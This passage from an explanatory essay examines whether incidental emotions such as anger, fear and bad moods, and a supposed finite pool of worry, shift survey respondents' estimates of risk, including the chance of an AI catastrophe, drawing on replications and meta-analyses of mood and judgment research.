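| All 23 | +0.22 | −0.21 | +0.34 |
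| Good events | +0.68 | −0.19 | +0.41 |
| Bad events | −0.20 | −0.22 | +0.28 |

The top row shows the theory's prediction, that anger shifts risk estimates in the same direction as happiness. The bottom row shows what Johnson and Tversky would predict, that anger shifts them in the same direction as fear. Lerner and Keltner had reported the top-row pattern for both good and bad events.

The top row is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of events. For anger, that is (11 × 0.68 − 12 × 0.20) / 23 = 0.22. All of the apparent optimism linked to anger therefore comes from expecting more good things. Ratings of good and bad events were also unrelated (a correlation of −0.01), so it is doubtful that the two belong in one measure of optimism.

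This matters for technology risk because surveys about AI catastrophe, nuclear accidents or toxic chemicals cover only bad events, and the theory failed on questions about bad events. If the pattern carried over to AI, angrier people would give higher estimates both of the chance that AI cures diseases and of the chance that it causes a catastrophe. They would differ from frightened people mainly in their estimates of good outcomes.

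Angrier people gave higher ratings to both good and bad events. Anger may not be the cause, because people who choose high numbers on an anger scale may also choose high numbers elsewhere. Happy and fearful people, by contrast, rated one kind of event higher and the other lower.

The theory's success with ambiguous events may be the same result again, because most of those events were good. By the 2001 classification, four of the seven ambiguous events were good. Lu and colleagues also asked their own participants how certain and controllable each event was, and by those ratings six of the seven most ambiguous events were good, with divorce the only exception. Anger was associated with optimism about ambiguous events under both classifications, but so few of those events were bad that the finding gives little reason to expect angry people to be optimistic about an ambiguous danger.

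Lu and colleagues also included hope, which is pleasant but, like fear, comes with uncertainty and little control. If appraisals matter more than pleasantness for ambiguous events, hopeful people should be pessimistic about them, as fearful people are, but they were optimistic. The team suggests that hope may be a mixture of feelings and hard to measure. That is possible, but the same explanation could be given for any emotion whose effects didn't match the prediction.

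However, the replication's scales measured how people usually feel rather than their mood at the time, which limits what it can show about the effect of a bad day. Lu and colleagues left out Study 4, which had induced emotions, because they wanted to confirm the associations first and thought that inducing emotions required a controlled laboratory. So the replication did not retest the claim that becoming angry changes a person's estimates.

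Angry people may also have been right about some of the bad events. The list included divorce, being sued and having a drinking problem, and someone with a bad temper may well face a higher chance of all three. If so, sound judgment raised their estimates and could have hidden a tendency for anger itself to lower them. This doesn't apply to an AI catastrophe, which is no likelier because one respondent has a temper. Participants were also comparing their own chances with other people's, and a disaster that kills everyone is equally likely for each person.

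These results are also hard to apply to surveys because they hold the other emotions constant. The figures for anger compare people who are equally fearful and equally happy but differ in how angry they are. In this sample, angrier people also tended to be more fearful (a correlation of 0.54), and without the adjustment they were slightly less optimistic overall than calmer people (a correlation of −0.15). Even if anger by itself did make people more optimistic, these figures suggest that the angry respondents in a poll would be slightly more pessimistic than the rest.

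### Taking risks and estimating them

Much of the research on fear and anger concerns what people choose, such as whether to gamble, rather than how likely they think a bad outcome is. Two people can agree that a bet has a 10 percent chance of ruin and still disagree about whether to take it, so an emotion could change someone's choice without changing their estimate of the risk.

In *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022), Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers reviewed 28 experiments on how incidental emotions affect choices. Anger made people more willing to choose risky options, but there was no evidence that fear, sadness or positive emotions had an effect. Financial consequences and the presence of other people made no detectable difference, though the reviewers note that small samples may have hidden such differences.

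*Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) cites an experiment in which angry people took more risks than frightened people in a gambling task with real stakes. It also suggests that anger may matter most when the risk involves punishing a wrong or deterring future ones, as is the case in many political choices but very few lotteries.

The results of the replication's disease problem, which put 600,000 lives at stake instead of 600, fit the review. Angrier people preferred the gamble, and fear made no detectable difference. But the association with anger was weak. The correlation between anger and risky choice was 0.10, below the 0.12 that Lu and colleagues had set before collecting data as the smallest effect they would care about. In the peer review that accompanies Chambers (2024), *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, one reviewer asked the team to make more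 use of that threshold and rely less on statistical significance.

Anger has the clearer effect on choices, while fear has the clearer effect on estimates of bad events, so findings about one can't replace findings about the other. For example, if fear has no effect in a gambling experiment, that is poor evidence that frightened and calm people will give the same probability of an AI catastrophe.

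### One election, two emotions

Suppose a polling firm has a hundred respondents who all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 24 percent, and then an election frightens half of them and angers the other half. If fear raises a person's log-odds by 0.3, the size of the woman's move from 24 to 30 percent, and anger lowers them by the same amount, the frightened half will now answer 30 percent and the angry half 19 percent. The average will be 24.4 percent, so the firm would conclude that the election had no effect, although it changed every respondent's estimate.

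If anger has no effect on estimates, as the 2006 study suggests, the angry half will stay at 24 percent and the average will be 27 percent. The woman's beliefs about AI regulation also justified an estimate of 27 percent after the election, so the firm could not tell from the average whether half its respondents had panicked or all of them had sensibly revised their views. If anger raises estimates of bad events about as much as fear does, the average will be close to 30 percent.

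The first case would at least be detectable, because the answers would spread out even though the average stayed the same. A firm that surveyed the same people both times could also see whose risk estimates rose and whose fell, and compare those changes with how afraid and how angry each person reported being.

Anger might also lower a risk estimate by making people too confident in protective measures. Baruch Fischhoff, quoted in a Medical News Today (2005) report on the one-year follow-up to the national experiment, warned that angry people may exaggerate the chance that anti-terror programs will succeed. Similarly, an angry voter who is sure that a tough new law would control AI companies could give a lower chance of catastrophe if she expects the law to pass.

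In a national telephone survey of Americans after 11 September, Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005, *Threat Anxiety and Support of Anti Terrorism Policies*) found that the highly anxious minority was less supportive of aggressive military action and less approving of President Bush. The majority, who thought the threat of more attacks was high but were not especially anxious, backed the administration's antiterrorism policies. The survey measured support for policies, not risk estimates, but it shows that pollsters can miss important differences when they treat everyone upset by an event as a single group.

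## The case that one worry crowds out another

Some psychologists think people can worry about only so much at once, so a new threat draws worry away from old ones. On this view, a war or an epidemic should leave people less alarmed about AI, whereas it should leave them more alarmed if fear spreads from one danger to others. If Tuesday's earthquake frightened the woman in the polling example, the view also implies that she should be less concerned about AI on Wednesday than she was on Monday. If her estimate follows her concern, it should fall below 24 percent, which would be contamination just as a rise would be.

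### A limited supply of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber popularized this idea as the "finite pool of worry". In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) asked why the public showed so little alarm about global warming. She argued that worry moves people to protect themselves, and that a slow, distant danger known mainly from statistics worries hardly anyone. Making the danger more vivid could raise that worry, but Weber warned that as worry about one risk rises, concern about others falls, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". Scientists and officials should therefore consider all the risks they want the public to keep in mind.

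Weber cited Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who proposed in 1991 that people have a limited, renewable supply of emotional resources. Their theory explains why people generally prefer emotional events to come at separate times. That preference falls far short of showing that the threat of a drought makes farmers care less about politics.

Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004) tested that claim in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*. They asked 14 Argentine farmers to plan the coming season's crops and rate their worry about four risks from 0 to 10. They then gave the farmers a forecast of La Niña, a climate pattern that tends to bring dry springs to the region, and asked them to plan and rate again.

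| Worry about | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Climate | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Prices of seed, fertilizer and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Crop prices | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Total | 28.9 | 31.3 |

The farmers worried more about the climate, as they should have, and half a point less about politics, although the political situation was the same in both rounds. This is weak evidence for a finite pool of worry. The drop in political worry was significant only at the 10 percent level, and no comparison group did the exercise twice without a forecast. Weber's 2006 summary gives only the changes for climate and politics, but worry about input prices rose twice as much as worry about the climate, and total worry went up. If the pool has a fixed size, total worry could rise only if the pool had not been full, and in that case worry about politics did not need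 to fall.

Farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 before the forecast and −0.47 after it. Neither correlation is statistically significant by the usual test, which requires a correlation of about 0.53 in either direction for a group of 14.

Weber also suggested that Americans' concern about terrorism after 11 September 2001 had reduced their concern about the environment and civil liberties. A blog post, *The Fear Budget Hypothesis*, reports that Americans' fear of crime in Gallup polls fell a month after the attacks and reached a twenty-year low in October 2002. But the post also notes that fear of crime had been falling for years.

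### The pandemic as a test

COVID-19 offered a much better test, because it was sudden and frightening and gave people no reason to think climate change less dangerous. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 2,777 UK residents in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Earlier research had suggested that the 2008 recession made people more doubtful that climate change was real or serious, so the team asked about both.

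People's beliefs about climate change did not weaken much. On three of four questions about how serious it was, answers did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the respondent's own family, ratings fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the UK, 43 percent chose COVID-19 and 42 percent chose climate change. For the world as a whole, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

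On Twitter, by contrast, the share of UK tweets with a location tag that contained the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent from March to August 2020. Adding tweets on a new topic lowers every other topic's share, but tweets containing "covid" were only about 1.5 percent of the total, far too few for this effect by itself to cut another topic's share by more than half. Some decline might have happened anyway, because the earlier year included large climate protests and the Australian wildfires.

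Rating a problem as serious isn't the same as worrying about it, and Evensen and colleagues called for measures closer to feeling. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber (2023), asked people in the United States, Italy and China directly about worry. As worry about COVID-19 and attention to it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

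*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, an early preprint by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), describes about 15,000 survey responses from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, along with 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. Most of the changes in the supplement's regression tables were small. Assuming the regressions use natural logarithms, a tenfold rise in daily COVID-19 cases went with a rise of about 0.14 points in worry about the economy and 0.02 points in worry about climate change. Worry about terrorism did not change, and people said they thought slightly less about both climate change and terrorism.

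The claim was stronger in the 2020 presentation, which used the phrase "worry begets worry" and included terrorism among the worries that had grown. The tables don't show an increase in worry about terrorism, and worry about climate change rose only very slightly. Worry about the economy rose more, as one would expect of reasonable people who saw businesses closing.

The project also surveyed 5,059 Americans in April 2020. Among people with similar politics, age, income and education, each extra point of worry about COVID-19 went with 0.49 points more worry about climate change, 0.17 about the economy, 0.07 about immigration and 0.01 about illegal immigration. These figures contradict the idea of a finite pool of worry, which would make them negative. A general bad mood doesn't seem to explain them well either, since it should raise all four worries by similar amounts. People who take scientists'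 warnings about viruses seriously may also take their warnings about the climate seriously.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from tweets. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, which covers Twitter from 2019 to 2021, reports that people tweeted less about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that climate tweets also expressed less fear and anxiety during surges of the virus. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. It held after adjustment for media coverage, climate disasters and major political events. Still, the people who kept tweeting about the climate during a surge may have been a calmer or more professional group than usual, so the average tweet could have changed without anyone worrying less.

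### Why attention might run out first

Attention takes time, and someone who spends the evening reading about hospitals can't spend it reading about glaciers. Worry, as surveys measure it, is closer to an opinion that a person gives when asked, and the question brings the subject back to mind. So a respondent may report as much worry as ever about something she hasn't thought about for a month. None of these studies tested this idea, but it would explain why the tweets and the survey answers differ.

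Another explanation, from Evensen and colleagues, is that climate change has become a permanent part of many people's pool of worry since the earlier studies. People's beliefs about a subject tend to settle as they become familiar with it. If this is why climate concern held up, concern about an AI catastrophe might be easier to displace, because fewer people have a settled view of it.

### Do stories about AI doom hide present harms?

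In debates about AI, the idea of a finite pool of worry usually appears as a complaint about distraction. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors asked people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. If people can only worry so much about AI, stories about extinction should reduce their concern about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

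Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people on Prolific, an online survey platform. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across topics.

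In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They then realized that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions.

As intended, people who read headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of AI's immediate harms, compared with the control group.

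| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only negative figure is from May, when people who had read about existential risk thought the immediate harms would matter less, as though job losses looked small beside extinction. That result narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests (adjusted p = 0.051), and it disappeared in June. The 95 percent interval for June, calculated from its p-value, runs from a drop of about 0.18 to a rise of about 0.40, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely. After the same correction, the only clear change in the table is February's rise of 0.18.

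The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss AI's present harms. They are weaker evidence about the woman and the earthquake, because both kinds of headline were about AI. A person who reads that AI could wipe out humanity might conclude that it is more powerful than she had thought, and reasonably raise her estimate of job losses too. Participants also answered questions about the immediate harms. If one worry crowds out another by taking up attention, those questions are likely to hide the effect, because they direct attention back to the harms.

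Newspapers, funders and governments also have limited attention, and a survey of individuals can't show how these institutions divide it, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out about Hoes and Gilardi's result. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the complaint that existential risk distracts from AI's immediate problems largely unsupported, because attention to those problems has held steady or grown alongside talk of existential risk. But interest in AI of every kind was growing, so the immediate problems may have received even more attention without that talk.

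### Lower on the list, but just as likely

The mood view and the crowding-out view can both be right, because ranking dangers by importance is different from estimating how likely each one is. When a new threat takes first place in a ranking, the others move down, even if nobody has changed their mind about them. But a person can raise her estimate of the chance of a pandemic without changing her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, since both could happen.

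Threats that would prevent one another are a small exception. If the woman comes to think there is an extra 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that would end AI development for good, she should lower her estimate from 24 percent to about 23.

Suppose instead that a large bank collapses on Tuesday. On Monday the woman ranks AI second among the country's problems and puts the chance of catastrophe at 24 percent. By Wednesday she fears for her savings and ranks AI fifth, but her gloom has raised her estimate to 30 percent. A poll would show her concern about AI falling if it asked only for the ranking, and rising if it asked only for the probability.

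Her new ranking isn't necessarily a mistake. The collapse gives her no evidence about how dangerous AI is, but it affects what the country should deal with first. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* lists this kind of deliberate reprioritization separately from the finite pool, since people may choose to set aside a slower danger while an urgent one lasts.

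The survey question "What is the most important problem facing the country?" allows only one answer, so it exaggerates crowding out. If 15 percent of respondents name AI, and a war then leads a third of the people who had named each problem to name the war instead, AI drops to 10 percent even if nobody thinks it has become less dangerous.

| Question, asked before and after unrelated bad news | If worry is finite | If a bad mood raises every estimate |
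|---|---|---|
| What is the most important problem? | Fewer people name AI | Fewer people may name AI, because the new threat takes their one answer |
| Rank these risks, including the new one | AI falls | AI may fall, because the new risk enters above it |
| How often have you thought about AI this week? | Less often | No clear prediction |
| How worried are you about AI, from 0 to 5? | Less worried | More worried |
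| What is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100? | Lower, if people base the number on their worry | Higher |

Only the last two questions clearly separate the views. A finite pool of worry would affect answers to the last one only if people convert worry into probability, and they often don't. The pandemic studies come closest to testing the worry question, and they found little or no crowding out. Hoes and Gilardi asked about likelihood, but on a scale of 1 to 10, and the news they used was about AI. No study here measured people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe before and after an unrelated disaster.

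Even without a disaster to distract them, people can think a risk is likely and still not make it a priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilization on AI, and that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for organizations that want the public to act, so they care about which issues people will put first. That is a different question from whether people think catastrophe is likely, and a forecaster could be wrong to treat the public's lack of action as a sign that they think it unlikely.

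## The case that the effect is small or absent in ordinary life

Johnson and Tversky's experiments with sad stories show that mood can change a risk estimate, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory or how large the change is. A polling firm would want to know both before attributing a respondent's estimate to a bad day. Some psychologists and political scientists think ordinary moods hardly matter. Much of their case comes from attempts to repeat a small telephone survey about life satisfaction that Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published in 1983.

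### The weather study

Schwarz and Clore thought their experiment in the odd little room looked artificial. In *Mood as Information* (2003), they explain how they found a more natural test. Schwarz was spending a year at the University of Illinois and had heard that gray Midwestern winters could depress a whole campus, so they relied on the weather to influence people's moods.

The researchers took phone numbers from the student directory and assigned each one to be called in sunny or rainy weather. The sunny days were the first two of spring after a long gray spell, and the rainy days came several days into a new period of low cloud and rain. An interviewer who pretended to be calling from out of town asked students how satisfied they were with their lives. In some calls the interviewer first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" In others the interviewer said the study was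 about how weather affects mood, and in the rest the weather did not come up.

*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983) reports 84 interviews. When nobody mentioned the weather, students were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones. When the interviewer mentioned it, ratings on rainy days were no longer lower, and ratings on sunny days did not change. The feelings-as-information theory predicts this pattern. The interviewers noticed only that people were "obviously" happier in the sun.

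The effect was very large. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, a post on the research methods blog Data Colada, puts it at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. On the same scale, people who married in the past year differ from people who lost a spouse by about 1.5 points, so the effect of a rainy day would be slightly larger than that difference.

The estimate is also very imprecise. If Schwarz and Clore spread the 84 students evenly over the six combinations of weather and opening remark, each group had 14 people. Simonsohn calculates that the answers had a standard deviation of about 1.69 points. With groups of 14, the 95 percent interval for the gap is then roughly 0.4 to 3 points, so a true effect a quarter the size of the reported one would fit the data.

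### What larger samples found

Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to 90,000 observations from an Australian household survey that includes a question on life satisfaction. Simonsohn describes the effect of weather they found as basically zero. The same people answer the survey repeatedly, so the team could compare each person's answers over time, which removes the large differences between cheerful and gloomy people. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless also found no effect in a sample of almost a million Americans.

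Schwarz and Clore's choice of days on which the weather should matter most does not seem to explain why their results differ from those of the Australian survey, which ran all year. Simonsohn points out that students were not unusually satisfied on the first sunny days of spring. The effect came from low ratings on the rainy days, which were ordinary because they followed other rainy days. Lucas and Lawless also found that weather had no more influence when it was unusual for the season or different from the days before. The Australian answers, with a standard deviation of 1.52, were no noisier than the students'.

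Some large studies do find that weather affects life satisfaction. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, in *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, used two Canadian health surveys and found that daily weather affected satisfaction, more so for women and for people in poor health. Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier?*, describes a large Chinese study in which people were slightly more satisfied on sunnier days. The weather may well have some effect, but a slight one would be hard to detect in a poll.

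Simonsohn concludes that the evidence is overwhelmingly against an effect of current weather on reported life satisfaction, but adds that this does not make the theory behind the 1983 study wrong. Schwarz had pointed out to him that the study was about people mistaking the source of a mood, and that weather was only a way to produce one. The large surveys never measured mood. If rain barely changes how people feel, a survey of any size will find no effect of rain on satisfaction, even if a real bad mood would lower it.

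A better test would change people's moods directly. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes nine such tests by Yap, Lucas and colleagues, with samples five to ten times as large as those in the original studies. Most of the nine effects were not statistically significant. On average, the groups' answers differed by about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the average effect in the original studies, where effects mostly ranged from 1 to 2.5.

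Those earlier studies averaged 11 people per group. With groups that small, a difference is statistically significant only if d is about 0.9 or higher. If the true effect is 0.15, any significant result must have overstated it about sixfold or more. Journals rarely published studies that found no significant effect.

Lucas has another reason for distrusting the early results. Writing about a sad event can lower life satisfaction through mood only to the extent that it lowers mood. *Sad mood and poor sleep are related to task-unrelated thoughts* used a strong method that left people about 1.4 standard deviations sadder than a neutral group. If each standard deviation of sadness lowered life satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations, the method would lower satisfaction by about 0.4. To lower it by 1.4, satisfaction would have to follow mood one for one, but people's ratings of their lives are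 steadier than their moods. When Eid and Diener measured both repeatedly over three months, mood varied considerably but life satisfaction changed little, and those small changes had little to do with mood.

The clearest large effect in this literature comes from political questions. Deaton found in Gallup data that people reported moderately lower life satisfaction when the interviewer had just asked them about politics. Nobody has established why, but the effect disappeared when the interviewer asked one question about the respondent's own life in between.

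### Disgust, stock market crashes and football games

The measured effects of unrelated feelings on several other kinds of judgment have often shrunk in the same way. For example, many psychologists believed that a foul smell or a disgusting taste makes people condemn wrongdoing more harshly. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, a meta-analysis of 50 published and unpublished studies, found an effect of only d = 0.11, strongest for tastes and smells, and correcting for publication bias reduced the estimate to −0.01. The paper concludes that even 0.11 is best read as an upper limit, because many of the experiments changed other things along with disgust.

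Financial risk-taking is closer to risk estimates. In 2015 Cohn and colleagues asked financial professionals to imagine a stock market crash or a boom, and those who imagined the crash then took less risk with real money (d = 0.42). The researchers thought fear was the reason. Asking people to imagine a crash is an example of priming, which means bringing something to mind to influence what a person does next.

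In *On the priming of risk preferences*, Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019) tested whether priming changes people's willingness to take risks, using four online experiments with 1,939 people. In the first, participants looked at a chart of a rising or falling market and described how they would invest. They then decided how much of a notional $200 to put into a gamble with an even chance of paying two and a half times the stake or losing it. The chart made no difference to their choices, but it had not stirred much emotion either. The team therefore ran three more experiments with a task changed to produce stronger fear. They found no systematic effect, whether or not the task changed people's emotions.

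Alempaki and colleagues suggest that the 2015 result may have been a false positive, that it may have overstated a smaller effect, or that imagined crashes may affect only people who invest for a living. Their experiments are good evidence against an effect as large as 0.42, but weaker evidence against one of 0.15. Their smallest comparison, between two groups of 143, would detect an effect of 0.15 only about one time in four. In the experiments where the task did change how people felt in general, those who felt better also took more risk. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that feelings may affect risk-taking even when the primes don't.

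The longest dispute is among political scientists, over whether voters punish politicians for events the politicians could not have caused. Healy, Malhotra and Mo reported in 2010 that when a college football team wins in the ten days before an election, the party in office gains an average of 1.6 percentage points in the team's home county (quoted in LegBranch's *Two of my Favorite Things*). They attributed this to well-being. A fan who feels good on election day also feels good about the incumbent, much as sad readers in the 1983 study felt bad about tornadoes.

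The Journal of Politics blog post *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections* calls the design of the football study compelling, because the result of a game is close to random, but argues that its finding of an effect on elections is probably wrong. Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes showed in 2015 that the supposed effect was stronger in counties where people cared less about college football. Professional games, which are more popular, had no effect. If fans' moods did affect elections, the effect should be stronger where people care more about college football, and professional games should have an effect too.

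The evidence from other countries is divided. *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events* studied Gaelic games, where an effect on politics seemed likely, and reached a skeptical conclusion. Kikuta and Ono, whose 2024 paper appears in Plausibly Exogenous' *Soccer Games* (2024), argue that irrelevant events do matter. They studied people's approval of their leaders using the Gallup World Poll, in which it is more or less chance whether an interview takes place before or after an international match.

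Later work has similarly weakened the evidence that shark attacks affect votes. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that shark attacks off New Jersey in the summer of 1916 reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote in the state's beach counties that November. Fowler and Andrew Hall later collected data on every fatal shark attack in American history and found little evidence that attacks generally hurt the president's party. The 1916 effect was also smaller and weaker when they analyzed the data in other reasonable ways.

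Researchers prefer to study football games rather than disasters because voters can have a sensible reason to react to some disasters, such as a slow government response. Votes and approval ratings are not estimates of risk, but if elation over a game can't change a vote, that is some reason to doubt that gloom over a game changes an estimate of AI risk.

### Smoking more without fearing less

The best evidence that unrelated feelings matter concerns behavior. *The role of incidental affective states in appetitive risk behavior* (Ferrer, Taber and colleagues, 2020) combined 91 experiments that put some people in a good or bad mood and left others in a neutral one. The experiments measured smoking, drinking, unhealthy eating and sexual risk-taking, along with related thoughts such as cravings and intentions. Negative feelings increased risky behavior (d = 0.29), as did stress (d = 0.48). The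 effects were larger in groups at clinical risk. Good moods generally made no difference unless something in the experiment also provoked a craving.

This is about twice the effect Yap and colleagues found for life satisfaction, and the meta-analysis included unpublished studies. But smoking and gambling are choices, not estimates of risk. A person under stress may smoke to calm down without changing her mind about how likely smoking is to kill her.

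If a bad mood raised a smoker's estimate of the chance of lung cancer, and she acted on that estimate, she would smoke less. She smokes more, so either her estimate didn't rise or the wish for relief outweighed it. Alempaki and colleagues found that people who felt worse took less risk with money, so the effect of feeling bad on behavior depends on what the risky choice offers. There is no way to convert a figure like 0.29 into a shift in a probability.

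*Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions* (Ferrer and Ellis, 2021) addresses perceived risk more directly, in a preregistered meta-analysis of eight experiments with 5,336 participants. The experimenters made people afraid or angry and then asked them about various risks. The emotion was integral if the risk matched its source and incidental if it did not. Incidental anger lowered perceived risk, while integral anger raised it. Where both kinds of emotion worked in the same direction, the integral kind had the larger effect.

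An unrelated emotion can therefore change how risky something seems, and this result comes from a much larger sample than those of the 1980s. It is also a reason not to apply effect sizes from studies of integral emotion (emotion about the thing being judged) to unrelated emotion. If the woman is furious with AI companies after the election, her anger should raise her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. On this evidence, anger about her taxes should lower that estimate, and by a smaller amount.

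### How large, and for how long

A d of 0.15 can be a larger shift than it sounds, because d measures a shift relative to how much people differ from one another, and people differ widely about AI. In the 2023 study, the median estimates of the concerned participants and the skeptics were 25 percent and 0.1 percent, which are 5.8 apart in log-odds. If the answers in a public poll had a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, a d of 0.15 would be a shift of 0.3, the same as the woman's move from 24 to 30 percent.

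This calculation uses a figure from studies of life satisfaction, and nobody has shown that it applies to probabilities. Still, it shows that an effect that looks trivial in a table of psychology results can shift answers in a survey about AI by several percentage points.

A poll's average would usually move much less, because a mood has to reach the respondents and last until the interviewer calls. If the firm takes ten days to complete its interviews and a bad mood lasts two, a fifth of the respondents would be in that mood even if the event upset everyone. Their shift of 0.3 in log-odds would become 0.06 in the average, which would move a result from 24 to about 25 percent. Two separate samples of 1,000 people could differ by up to about 0.18 by chance, so the firm would not detect the change.

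How long such effects last is uncertain. Alempaki and colleagues cite work suggesting that unconscious primes influence people for less than a second, but also an experiment in which a prime's effect seemed to last quite a while. The effect Deaton found disappeared after one intervening question, while the football studies assume that a win can matter for up to ten days. In the Chinese study, people reported slightly fewer symptoms of depression after a sunnier week, so some feelings may build up over days. A disaster that stays in the news could renew a mood every evening, unlike a film clip or a football game.

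Moods that vary from person to person distort a survey average less than moods that many respondents share. If one respondent has argued with her sister and another has just been promoted, any effects of their moods on their answers largely cancel out. A forecaster who works alone doesn't get this benefit, because her judgment isn't averaged with anyone else's.

### What defenders of the effect reply

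Some defenders say that many failed studies did not induce a strong enough mood. This is a fair objection to the weather studies, consistent with Simonsohn's caution, and to the first of Alempaki's experiments. It doesn't explain the later experiments that changed emotions without changing choices, or Mandel and Vartanian's film clips, which frightened and angered students without changing their ratings of Bush and bin Laden. The objection also implies that if a change in the weather or an imagined crash is too weak to shift an answer, so are most of the ups and downs of a respondent's week.

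Another reply is that people discount a mood once they know where it came from. Respondents in the Australian survey answered many questions before the one on life satisfaction, and may already have attributed their mood to something else. Simonsohn answers that the Illinois students had also spent the day making judgments about their friends, their classes and probably the weather before they were phoned. The reply works only if a mood regains its influence over several hours but not over the few minutes between survey questions, which he grants is possible.

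If attributing a mood to its cause protects people's judgments, it should do so best right after a large public event. Someone who spent the night watching election results knows why she feels terrible. Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger may most influence unrelated judgments after it has faded into irritability with no obvious cause. If so, the woman's estimate would be more likely to be affected the following week than on Wednesday, when the firm called.

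The most important reply for AI is that people have no settled answer to give. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, argue that people work out how satisfied they are with their lives on the spot, from whatever comes to mind, including their mood, rather than recalling a stored answer. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, objects that such experiments show only what can influence an answer, because the experimenter has arranged for that influence to be present. In an ordinary survey, people may think about their health and marriage instead.

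People can rate their life satisfaction consistently because they know a lot about their lives. Lucas reports that when interviewers asked about life satisfaction twice within an hour, the two answers correlated at 0.62, and both correlated at 0.40 to 0.50 with answers from earlier years. The questions in between made little difference. Most people have no comparable knowledge about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and they have no base rate (a known frequency of past cases) to look up. A mood could therefore influence that answer far more than it influences a rating of their own lives.

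The charity experiment gives this case some support, because mood mattered only when the recipient was anonymous. The instability of estimates about AI does too. For example, the concerned group's estimate fell from 40 to 25 percent when the researchers reworded a question and gave them more time to think.

But unstable answers are not necessarily affected by mood. If people with no settled view pick a number almost at random, their answers will vary widely from week to week, but the variation will cancel out in the average. Mood contaminates the average only if bad moods push answers in one direction. More time to think can also change an estimate for good reasons, so the drop in the concerned group's estimates is not evidence about mood.

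The reply also fits poorly with findings on other judgments. Moral judgments have no base rate, yet disgust hardly changed them, though people may have firm moral views to fall back on. Johnson and Tversky found large effects on estimates of deaths, for which official counts exist. The size of the effect presumably depends on how much the respondent knows, and their participants did not know the counts. Judgments about AI catastrophe and tornado deaths would then be more alike than the argument about base rates suggests.

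Even if mood influences judgments on unfamiliar questions more, it might not push them in the expected direction. Västfjäll and colleagues describe an experiment in which people sat in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. The unpleasant room made them less satisfied with their lives but more satisfied with their housing, apparently because their own rooms looked good by comparison. In the same way, the woman might hear about an earthquake that killed thousands and then see AI as less dangerous by comparison.

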